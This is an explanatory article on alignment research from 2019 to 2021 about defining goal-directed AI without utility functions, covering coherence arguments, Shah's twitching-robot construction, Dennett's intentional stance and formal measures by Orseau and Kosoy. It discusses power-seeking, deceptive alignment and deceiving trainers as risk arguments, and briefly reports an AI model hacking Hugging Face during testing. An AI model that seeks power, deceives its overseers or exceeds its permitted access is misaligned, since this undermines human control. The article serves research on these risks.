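# Defining goal-directed AI without utility functions: the criteria proposed in alignment writing, 2019–2021

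## Why some alignment writers gave up the utility function

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a system is goal-directed if it pursues some outcome or aim of its own. A chess program arguably does this within the limits of the chessboard, while a pocket calculator does not. The notion matters because the best-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous is that a capable goal-directed system with the wrong goal would work against anyone who stood in its way. For years alignment writers used a definition from economics and decision theory, in which an agent with a goal is one that maximizes a utility function. From the end of 2018, several of them came to think that this definition fits every system, even a twitching robot, and so can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others. They began to look for another definition.

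### From preferences to power

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An expected utility maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If such an agent rates an apple at 10, a pear at 6 and nothing at 0, it will take a sure pear over a fair coin toss for the apple, because the toss has an expected utility of 5.

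The usual argument for choosing as if maximizing a utility function is that an agent that does not can lose things it values and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an example. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has what it started with, less three cents, and will make the same trades again, a pattern called a money pump. No utility function describes the agent, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

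A coherence argument generalizes the example. The conclusion is that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or follow a strategy for which some alternative never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The theorem that writers cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from four axioms about preferences between gambles. One of them, transitivity, rules out circular preferences like those in the fruit example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI. He argued that strong optimization should remove any waste that is easy to spot, so people should not expect to predict any incoherence in a highly optimized agent's behavior.

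The danger comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips both do better with more computers and more money, and neither can pursue its goal once someone switches it off. Because power helps with nearly any goal, a very capable system might seek it even if its goal is harmless. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*.

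Put the two ideas together and there seems to be a short road from intelligence to catastrophe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had met versions of it often enough to write it out, in a comment under Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). In paraphrase:

1. There will be superintelligent agents.
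2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, and so will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. One can therefore model it as an expected utility maximizer.
4. It therefore goes after the means that serve almost any goal, and kills everyone.

### Shah's construction

Shah had rejected the passage from the third step to the fourth in December 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). His reason is that anything at all passes the third step. Take any policy, that is, any rule that fixes an action for every possible history of the world so far. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 if it does not. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, and no step offers more than 1, so the policy maximizes U. Nothing in this depends on what the policy is. (The construction was not new, and Shah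 did not pretend that it was.)

A robot that twitches at random will do as an example. Let it have two moves, a twitch to the left (L) and a twitch to the right (R), and let it run for three steps in a room where nothing else happens, so that a history is just the list of twitches so far. Seven histories can come before a twitch: the empty one, two of length one and four of length two. Toss a coin for each of them in advance to settle what the robot will do there. One possible set of tosses yields this utility function:

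| History h | U(h, L) | U(h, R) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| L, L | 0 | 1 |
| L, R | 1 | 0 |
| R, L | 1 | 0 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 |

The robot twitches right, then left, then left again, and collects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Of the seven other possible runs, three come to 2, three come to 1, and left-right-right comes to 0. So the robot is a perfect maximizer of U, and it would have been a perfect maximizer of some other U had the coins fallen differently. There is a blunter version for an observer who saw the run and not the coins: give 1 to the whole run right-left-left, and 0 to the other seven. (Where a wrong twitch could keep the robot running for longer, a departure from the policy might pay for itself in later steps. The repair is to give 0 for every step after the first departure.)

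A robot that twitches because its motor is wired to random numbers can't be drained of money through a series of trades, since there is nothing it wants to trade. It would not seek power either. One reader objected that a robot whose goal was to twitch would have to guard against breaking down, and might seize resources to do so. Shah agreed that this applied to a superintelligent agent that *tries* to twitch as much as possible, but replied that random numbers wired to a motor are not trying to do anything.

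Shah saw no reason why the robot had to be stupid, so limiting concern to intelligent systems would not necessarily rule it out. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but never influences its twitches. He granted that no one would build such a robot, but that objection relies on facts about what people build, not on the theorem. He also granted that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed most of the time, because a function must be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

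Two familiar worries about AI both need the premise that the system is goal-directed, which neither establishes. Omohundro derived his convergent means for systems that he defined as having goals, without showing that an AI would have them. The warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster holds only for certain kinds of function. For example, a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, and the only harm from that error would be a stubbed toe.

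One possible way out is to keep the utility function but allow only simple ones. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) takes this approach. Fernandez thought Shah's argument was technically sound but incomplete. Another possible way out is to examine more closely what the outcomes are.

### States or whole trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that coherence in the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting is a property of an agent's preferences at one moment. Those preferences are hypothetical, because the outcomes exclude one another and nobody ever observes the agent choosing among all of them. Yudkowsky's claim, however, was about behavior that people observe over time. Applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern idea of coherence to that behavior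 requires deciding what counts as an outcome, and Ngo considered two possible definitions.

An outcome might be a state, a snapshot of the whole universe at one instant. On this reading an agent is coherent if one can give each state s a fixed value v(s) such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility of a state is its own value plus that of the best way of going on from it:

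U(s) = v(s) + maxₐ E[U(s′) | s, a]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the probability-weighted average. An outcome might instead be a trajectory, one complete way the universe could play out.

Ngo illustrates the difference with a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the traveler has paid $150 to end up back at the starting point, which is the money pump again. If outcomes are trajectories, the traveler may prefer a life that contains a round trip to one that does not. No behavior could then be incoherent, because some utility function always ranks the trajectory that occurred highest. This is a cruder version of Shah's construction. Yudkowsky used loops of this kind as examples of incoherence, so he must have been treating outcomes as states.

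No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states of the world, and many sensible goals are not about them. Suppose an author hopes to write a book that will find at least one reader in every year of the next millennium. The state of the world at any one moment can't establish whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who keep promises because they promised, or who want to act honorably, also seem to care about how things happen and not only about how they turn out. A definition of coherence under which all these people are incoherent is a poor guide to what an advanced AI would want.

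Taken literally, the axioms also fail to rule out any behavior when preferences are over states of the world. The traveler who comes back to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip, so the world is in a new state. Since every choice is between new states, no series of choices can reveal circular preferences. In ordinary life people ignore such details. Somebody who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, even though only the second offer comes with the memory of a refusal. But deciding which details to ignore takes human judgment, which the axioms don't supply. In a revised version, Ngo added two more gaps. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent, and for an agent with imperfect information, there is always some peculiar set of starting beliefs on which its actions looked best.

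Ngo concluded that formal coherence should go, as a predictor of real behavior, and that Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness should replace it, since that notion is at least openly subjective. (He later lost confidence that the two definitions were useful, while standing by the general argument.)

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, thought part of the utility-function approach could be saved. He noted that decision theorists usually treat outcomes as coarse-grained, with distinctions only where somebody might care, rather than as microscopic descriptions of the universe. He proposed grouping trajectories into classes and treating each class as an outcome. Two trajectories belong to the same class if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish a robot that twitches right-left-left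 from one that twitches left-right-left, so both runs fall in one class and must get the same number. The table above is then no longer a legitimate utility function, and Shah's construction fails for the twitching robot.

This does give the coherence claim some content, but Ngo answered that the content comes from elsewhere. To draw the classes, one must already know what kinds of things optimizers in this world care about, and someone who knows that can argue directly about an AI's likely goals, so the coherence theorem adds little. Dai seems right on the narrow point that Shah's objection does not apply to at least one reading of Yudkowsky's claim. Ngo is right that the argument under this reading depends mostly on facts about the world.

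### A pressure on systems that already have goals

Grace, who works at AI Impacts, thought both sides had been wrong to treat the matter as one of logical implication. She argued that predicting what advanced AI will be like requires probabilities, since a consideration can make some behavior unlikely without making it impossible. She also argued that coherence is about how well an agent's actions fit what it wants and believes, so being able to invent a utility function that fits the agent's behavior does not show that the agent is coherent.

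She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will agree to the other's outing. The two cars behave identically from the outside, but only the second couple is in conflict, and they will probably drive off sooner or later.

Suppose the twitching creature, which Grace names Alex, has conflicting preferences and twitches because of them. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it will, and its behavior will change too, even though an outsider never had grounds to call it incoherent. Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for its owner at $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner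 now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An odd preference about prices could justify these choices. But if the program merely likes memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and a rival without the fault would have an advantage.

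Grace guessed that an agent making its preferences more consistent would usually move toward ordinary goals. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It ends up wanting roughly what it wanted before and wastes less effort getting it. She did not claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. According to AI Impacts, it acts only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Humans are still incoherent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years.

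Shah replied that he had never meant to deny any of this. In the exchange that followed, Grace distinguished two senses of "having goals." A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximize expected utility. The argument for danger then requires two steps: superintelligent machines will weakly have goals for some reason, and anything that weakly has goals has reason to become something that strongly has them. Coherence arguments apply to the second step, and Shah agreed that the argument makes sense there, though the strength of the effect is unknown. These arguments don't show why a system with no goals would come to weakly have them. Grace and Shah also agreed that the pressure toward strongly having goals probably vanishes for a system with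 no goals at all.

It is still an open question whether an advanced AI would even weakly have goals. Shah thought it probably would, but that this was far from obvious and depended on how people build the system. He doubted, for instance, that the language model GPT-3 cares about anything. In a 2026 comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect goals. He argued that training that grades a system on later outcomes would remove any tendency to run in circles, and he cited the hack of the AI firm Hugging Face by a model that OpenAI was testing (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). This is a good reason, but it relies on a fact about how companies train AI, and Shah was objecting to people who thought they could do without such facts.

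Ngo was less satisfied than Shah. He thought nobody yet knew what it would mean for a real agent, as opposed to one in a formal model, to be an expected utility maximizer, and that a better argument that AI systems will become one did not help with that. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but she suggested that what makes something inside an agent a preference is a tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this defines preferences by behavior again.

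He compared utility with the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it does not follow that they have health points. A doctor who talked about points instead of health would only make a poorly understood subject seem clear.

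Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, liked the analogy but used it to argue the other way. He described a hypothetical proof that the best way to sort wounded patients uses a quantity that behaves just like health points: similar injuries lower it by similar amounts, and zero means probable death. Such a proof would be a great advance, he argued, even if nobody could yet define "damage". Ngo conceded that health points could be useful in triage, which he likened to the use of utilities in economics, but he was worried about design. An engineer who set out to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways, because the concept has no meaning at that level. Ngo thought that anyone who wants to know how an AI comes to have goals, and which ones, is in the engineer's position and has to talk about concepts, instincts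 and desires and the part each plays in thinking.

### Behavior, mechanism and planning

If a utility function does not distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't, some other criterion must, and alignment writers have looked for it in different places. A robot that crosses a room to reach its charger can serve as an example.

A behavioral criterion is based only on what a system does, or would do, in various situations. For example, one could move the charger or put a chair in the way and see whether the robot still reaches the charger. Such a criterion needs to exclude the twitching robot in Shah's construction, since otherwise it wouldn't distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

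A mechanistic criterion is based on the internal process that produces the behavior. Applying it to the robot means looking inside for particular parts, such as a map of the room and a routine that compares routes. Grace's example of the parked cars is a reason to want such a criterion. The difficulty, which Ngo raised with her, is saying which internal features count without falling back on behavior.

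Under a planning-based criterion, a system is goal-directed if it considers courses of action and chooses between them by their predicted results, whatever algorithm it uses. A trained neural network could meet this criterion even if nobody could find a separate map or route-comparing routine inside it. Shah's example of an accurate predictor that never influences a twitch would fail, because the system doesn't use the predictions to choose anything. A robot that follows a magnetic strip along the floor would also fail, however reliably it reaches the charger.

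## Deciding what the definition has to do

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, and keeps it on for longer if someone opens a window. People who agree about everything it does can still disagree about whether it is goal-directed, because they need the term for different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a system with beliefs and desires, because doing so predicts what it will do. A definition that covers thermostats looks far too broad to someone who wants to know whether advanced AI would seek power.

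A definition of goal-directedness can start from shared intuitions, by identifying what is common to the systems people readily describe as having goals. Alternatively, it can start from the argument that goal-directed AI would be dangerous, by asking what property would make that argument hold.

Shah left this choice open in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He accepted the argument that if an AI has goals, a slightly wrong one leads to disaster. But he thought it unclear which behavior counts as goal-directed, and he offered several intuitions instead of a definition.

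### Five tests from the literature

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that starts from intuitions about goal-directedness. They followed a suggestion by Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science. On this view, a definition should mostly agree with intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and overriding one intuition requires solid support from most of the others. The three collected the ideas about goals that kept recurring in alignment writing, philosophy and psychology, and turned each into a test for proposed definitions. They did not claim to share all of these intuitions. They assumed that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but left open whether one can always say which of two systems is more goal-directed.

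1. Not every utility function can count as a goal. This test comes from Shah's construction.
2. The definition should come with a way to explain a system by its goals, and the more goal-directed the system is, the better this explanation should predict its behavior compared with a purely mechanical one. The source is Dennett.
3. The more goal-directed a system is, the better it should adapt when its environment changes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed behavior with habit in this way for more than fifty years, and Shah used the same idea.
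4. The more goal-directed a system is, the further ahead it should look. This comes from alignment writers, including Ngo.
5. A goal-directed system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should move toward it. The authors drew this from Dennett's assumption that a system with goals acts rationally on its beliefs, and from work on inferring people's goals from imperfect behavior.

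A definition can pass the first test by admitting only some utility functions, or by describing goals in other terms, such as the system's own concepts. Shah was sure that "human well-being" should count as a goal and that "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he did not know how to draw the line in theory.

The fifth test separates two senses of "competence", which are how much a system can achieve and how efficiently it pursues its goal. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a grandmaster does, and on Dennett's view they differ in what they believe about the position. How many opponents a player can beat therefore matters little, provided the player is good enough for an observer to tell what the goal is. (A definition based on a system's internals does not require even that.) How directly the player moves toward a win is supposed to matter more. This half of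 the test was proposed with some doubt because of the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that chooses at random from, say, the best 5% of actions instead of always taking the best one, in the hope of reaching the goal without the side effects of extreme optimization. If that works, efficiency may have more to do with how dangerous a goal-directed system is than with whether it has a goal.

The review notes that far-sightedness, its fourth test, is prominent only in alignment writing. In neuroscience, and for Dennett, a system that considers only the immediate effects of its actions can still have a goal. The review suggests that alignment writers insist on the long term because of the dangers they have in mind, since a system has to look beyond the present to see the use of gathering resources or deceiving the people who train it. If so, the fourth test comes from the argument about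 risk rather than from general intuitions about goals, and the review, which set out from intuitions, had already begun to work backward from the danger.

### Judging a definition by the risk argument

Kokotajlo, commenting on the review, thought it should have worked backward throughout, from the standard arguments about AI risk to a definition under which they make sense. If no such definition existed, he would welcome that, because the arguments would then be wrong. He also proposed a simple way to begin, which was to call a system goal-directed if it is relevantly similar to a clear case. His clear case was a system that represents a way the world could be, considers a range of plans for bringing it about, and follows the plan that seems most effective. He liked the word "relevantly" because nobody can say which similarities are relevant without first saying why the question matters.

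Shah's position was close to this. He had told the authors that their section on explanation reasonably described what people mean by goals, but that he doubted he could learn much from it about AI risk, which was why he wanted a definition. He had no objection to using the five tests to look for definitions, but he would choose the definition that made the risk argument work best.

Shimi agreed that the purpose of the research was to make sense of the risk arguments. But he had little hope of showing that *no* property makes them work, because that would mean ruling out every possible definition. People who talk about goal-directedness seem to have a cluster of similar concepts in mind, and he preferred to bet that the risk arguments would fare about as well with a definition drawn from this cluster as with any other. If researchers could make the cluster precise, they could then check whether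 the arguments hold, and he expected them to. Kokotajlo answered that trying hard to find a concept that works would be a better way to show that none does. He would not be satisfied by the failure of a concept taken from other people's usage.

There is also a practical difficulty with the bet, which is that the risk arguments have to wait until somebody has made the cluster precise. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a reference entry that Shimi helped to edit, still described the concept as in need of formalization in December 2024. (That year MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, did define a formal measure, and proved that it has several properties they thought such a measure should have. This is close to the review's way of working.)

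The day after the review came out, Shimi published a second post explaining why he had given up on working backward. He had tried it on Omohundro's list of means that are useful for almost any goal. The arguments for the first two items, self-improvement and becoming more rational, both depend on the assumption that a system with a goal will do things that clearly make it better at reaching that goal. Shimi found this assumption behind every item on the list and, as far as he knew, behind every other risk argument that relies on goals. Working backward had led him to the same notion that the intuitions were about. He concluded that he might as well define that notion directly, then test the definition first against intuitions and then against the risk arguments.

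He may have stopped too soon. The assumption he found in the risk argument is vague, but it still implies requirements for goal-directedness, and they are stricter than Dennett's. A system that improves itself because this will help it later must be able to predict that benefit and base its choice on the prediction, and a thermostat does neither.

Ngo objected that the two approaches were hardly distinct. He argued that intuitions about human goals would miss a lot, and that anyone who consulted intuitions about superintelligent machines was already more or less working backward. He also doubted that there was a single fundamental property to find, since nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy either. He proposed to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits, identify the traits that make a system much more dangerous but only slightly more capable, and look for training methods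 that prevent them. Shimi conceded that he was growing less sure of his distinction. By then the two disagreed mostly about the order of the work, since Shimi still wanted to find a basic concept first and fit it to alignment afterward, though he would accept a definition that went against some intuitions if it suited the risk arguments.

The order matters because each starting point carries a different risk of error. The argument from goals to danger has two premises:

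- Advanced AI will be goal-directed.
- Capable goal-directed systems seek power.

"Goal-directed" has to mean the same thing in both.

A definition that starts from intuitions may make the first premise easy to establish but the second false. In reply to Fernandez's proposal, Shah pointed out that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal. He asked whether they should therefore worry that laptops will take over the world. One reply was that the definition was also meant to cover mice, that nobody should want it to imply that mice are dangerous, and that the danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the system appears to be. That is fair, since the second premise is only about capable systems. But it also means that someone could measure a system's goal-directedness correctly and learn nothing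 about how dangerous it is.

A definition that starts from the risk argument may go wrong in the opposite way. If "goal-directed" means "having whatever makes a capable system seek power," the second premise is true by definition, and the first becomes the claim that advanced AI will have whatever makes it seek power, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah had already advised against this. He regarded seeking power as a consequence of having a goal, not its defining feature, because power serves so many different goals. He also described how people might make this mistake. When they don't understand how an intelligent system works, they tend to assume that it is pursuing a goal, because they have no better model of it. If they then infer that it will seek power, they have in effect made seeking power part of what "intelligent"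 means. He did not think anyone would endorse the argument in that form, but he suspected that some people's confidence in it rested on this habit.

Working backward can avoid this mistake, as long as the resulting definition does not mention power. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a series of posts from 2020, starts from the worry that AIs will gain too much power over humans. He distinguishes three ways this could happen. AIs might seek power as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or get it without trying, for example because humans gave it to them. Most of his discussion concerns power as a means, and he gives six traits of a system with goals, such as considering long plans and choosing between them by their outcomes. None of the six is a tendency to seek power, so the definition leaves open whether a system with these traits would seek it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's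 2021 definition of agentic planning also works this way. No definition of goal-directedness will help with power that humans hand over, because a system can receive it without having any goals.

### Systems that nobody has built yet

Ngo wanted something else from a definition. Shimi, Campolo and Collman had complained that his six traits show how goal-directedness emerges and say less about what a goal-directed system will do. He replied that there are two kinds of prediction to consider. One can predict what an existing system will do next from what it has done so far, which is what Dennett's approach offers. One can also predict how a system that nobody has yet observed will behave, given how people train it. Ngo thought that the second kind mattered more, for three reasons:

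1. There were no artificial general intelligences to study, so anyone asking whether they would be goal-directed had to talk about how the trait might arise.
2. A system might behave well in training only because it has other aims that good behavior serves for the time being, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Observed behavior is then not enough.
3. If people do build a system that is goal-directed in a dangerous way, they will need to know why it turned out like that and how to change the training so that it does not happen again.

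Shimi did not want to divide definitions this way. He thought researchers should first find a definition that they can check in a given system, including through interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), and that tells them broadly what the system will do. They would consider training afterward, when asking which degrees of goal-directedness are possible or likely. He thought checking the system's internals might also help with deception, since the check would not depend on the system's good behavior. He conceded Ngo's third reason, agreeing that understanding how goal-directedness emerges would be crucial.

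Ngo granted that he had overlooked definitions that one checks using interpretability, though he noted that Dennett's is not one of them. He thought the two tasks have to be done together in practice, by starting with a tentative definition, finding examples and counterexamples, and adjusting the definition. He thought the examples should mostly be systems people could actually build, and he saw little use here for thought experiments like the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

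His second reason is a strong objection to any definition that relies only on observed behavior, but it does not count against Shimi's. His first reason requires more than a definition can give. Even if we know that long-term planning is one of the dangerous traits, we also need a theory of training to know which training methods produce it. A definition can name traits that such a theory could be about, and "planning" is a better candidate than "behavior that is easiest to explain by a goal."

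The purposes in these exchanges call for different things:

| Purpose | What the definition needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To capture what people mean by having a goal | Agreement with intuitions in clear cases, as in the five tests | It picks out something harmless |
| To assess the argument that AI would seek power | A property that advanced AI might well have and that would lead a capable system to seek power, described without mentioning power | It assumes the conclusion |
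| To predict what an existing system will do | A way to check the system, and better predictions than a mechanical account gives | The system behaves well only during the check |
| To predict systems that nobody has built | Traits that one can connect to methods of training | Nobody knows which methods produce the traits |

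## Testing whether a goal is the best explanation of behavior

Under one behavioral criterion, a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behavior better from the goal it seems to have than from how it works, or equally well from a shorter description. The idea is Dennett's, and several researchers have since expressed it mathematically.

### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore its makeup and assume that it works as designed. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction can fail if the clock isn't working properly. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out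 what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

The intentional stance is most useful when the physical and design stances take too much work to apply. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a chess computer so complex that even its designers could not predict its moves from the program. An opponent can still work out which move would be best and expect the computer to make it. Few of the legal moves in a typical position are reasonable, so this rules out most of them even when it does not single out one.

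The stance also seems to work on things that plainly have no goals, such as the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. Dennett imagined that the lectern believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. He argued that the stance adds nothing in this case, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot has the same defect, because it is also chosen to match behavior that is already known.

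Fernandez defends utility functions with a similar point. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposed that a system is goal-directed if modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is more efficient than modeling it as a mechanism. The more efficient model may be the one that takes less effort to use. Someone could predict a chess program perfectly by working through its source code on paper, but imagining how to win from its position is much quicker. The more efficient model may also be the shorter one. A program that predicts the twitching robot only has to print "twitch" repeatedly, while a program that modeled the whole world and chose the twitches that maximize Shah's utility function would be longer and predict no better.

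### Counting the bits

For example, suppose a robot on a 10 × 10 grid can move up, down, left or right. A mechanical description of its behavior is a table with one move for each of the 100 cells. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits.

If the robot always follows a shortest route to one particular cell, its behavior can also be described by naming that cell and letting a planner work out the moves. With 100 cells to choose from, the name takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The description must also include the planner's program and a way to break ties, because two moves are equally good from any cell outside the target's row and column. If the robot always moves sideways first, one short rule covers every tie, but if its choices follow no pattern, each of the 9 × 9 = 81 tied cells needs its own bit. The total is then about 88 bits plus the planner, so naming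 the goal still saves space if the planner takes fewer than 112 bits.

The saving grows with the size of the grid. On a grid of 100 by 100, the table takes 20,000 bits and the name of the target takes 13.3 bits, while the planner stays the same length. On an open floor, though, "go sideways to column 7, then up or down to row 3" is a mechanical rule about as short as the goal description, and it predicts equally well. The robot is then a borderline case, like a thermostat. If there were walls in the way, that rule would fail, but a planner with a map of the walls would still work.

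Now suppose the robot repeatedly circles a block of four cells, moving right, down, left and up. A table that gives the next move for each possible last move takes 4 × 2 = 8 bits, and the first move takes another 2, so 10 bits describe any number of laps.

Describing the robot's moves with a goal takes many more bits than the mechanical rule does. Suppose the target is below and to the right of the block. Moves right and down bring the robot closer, while moves left and up take it away, so half of its moves are mistakes. For each move, the description needs one bit to record whether it was a mistake and another to record which of the two possible moves it was. Six laps, or 24 moves, take 48 bits, the same as listing the moves without a goal. Specifying the target adds 6.6 bits and saves none, and no other target gives a much shorter description. A utility function built like Shah's would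 fit perfectly, but it would have to encode the moves, so it could not be shorter than the mechanical rule.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the comparison of lengths with a comparison of probabilities. A device, in their terms, is a system that one describes directly by its responses to inputs. An agent is a system that one describes by the function it optimizes. Each class contains many hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives the observed behavior some probability. Averaging over the devices, with each weighted by its prior probability, gives a number M_d, and averaging over the agents in the same way gives M_g. The observer starts with even odds between the two classes, so Bayes' rule gives

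P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses among four moves based only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations, and so 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, devices that always make the same move in a given situation. Devices can also respond at random, and in each situation the prior treats all possible sets of probabilities for the four moves as equally likely. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. It makes a mistake with probability ε and a best move otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

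The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves, so they knew what each one ought to look like.

| Path | Probability that the triangle is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns away to the green one | 1.00, if agents can change goals |
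| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The roundabout path to the blue balloon is encouraging because it shows that the test can detect a goal that is pursued inefficiently. The triangle wasted 30 steps, yet the odds against its being a device were about 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple set of responses would be unlikely to lead there.

The method can only choose between a device and an agent, so it picks one even when neither explains the behavior well, as happened with the random path. The experimenters scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so lower is better. The devices scored 141.6 and the agents 144.1, both worse than the 138.6 that guessing blindly among four moves 100 times would score. The method still chose the device because its score was the lower of the two.

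A system can pass this test without planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a network that plays at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues considered this a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network. Under a criterion based on planning, it would be doubtful whether the network is goal-directed.

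In the experiments, limiting the agents to four goals kept contrived goals out. The general theory instead uses a simplicity prior, which gives a weight of 2^−ℓ to any reward function or device that takes ℓ bits to describe. But a device can be a program that contains both a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of the planner, however long one watches. The proposed remedy is a prior that also penalizes computing time, since planning is slow. If agents are exempt from that penalty, however, nearly everything may look like an agent, so the suggested correction is to penalize complex goals twice as heavily. The general theory does not settle how large these penalties should be.

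### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy also wanted to exclude utility functions that merely copy a system's behavior, but she compared the goal with something else. She asked how hard it would be for any system to do as well. Let π be the system's policy, U a utility function, and ζ a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the environment. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that, for every policy π′:

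if E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π], then K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here E[U | ζ, π] is the expected utility of following π, given the beliefs ζ. The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) penalizes contrived beliefs by measuring how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favors simple environments. In words, any policy that serves the goal at least as well as π takes at least g more bits to write down than the goal and the beliefs together.

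Shah's construction shows almost no goal-directedness under this definition. The policy π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π, so K(π) must exceed K(U) by at least g. If U is a copy of π, the two are about equally long, so g is about zero. For a chess grandmaster, g is large, because the rules and the aim of checkmate take little space to describe, while playing at that level takes a great deal of stored knowledge or calculation.

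Kosoy's first version counted the computing time and memory a policy's program used as well as its length. Length alone seemed insufficient because "find the best policy for U and follow it" is a short program for any goal, so a good policy would never need a long one. She later noticed that length is enough if the beliefs are as general as ζ₀, because no program can compute that prior. But this also means that no computer could run a policy with unlimited g, which she called perfectly goal-directed.

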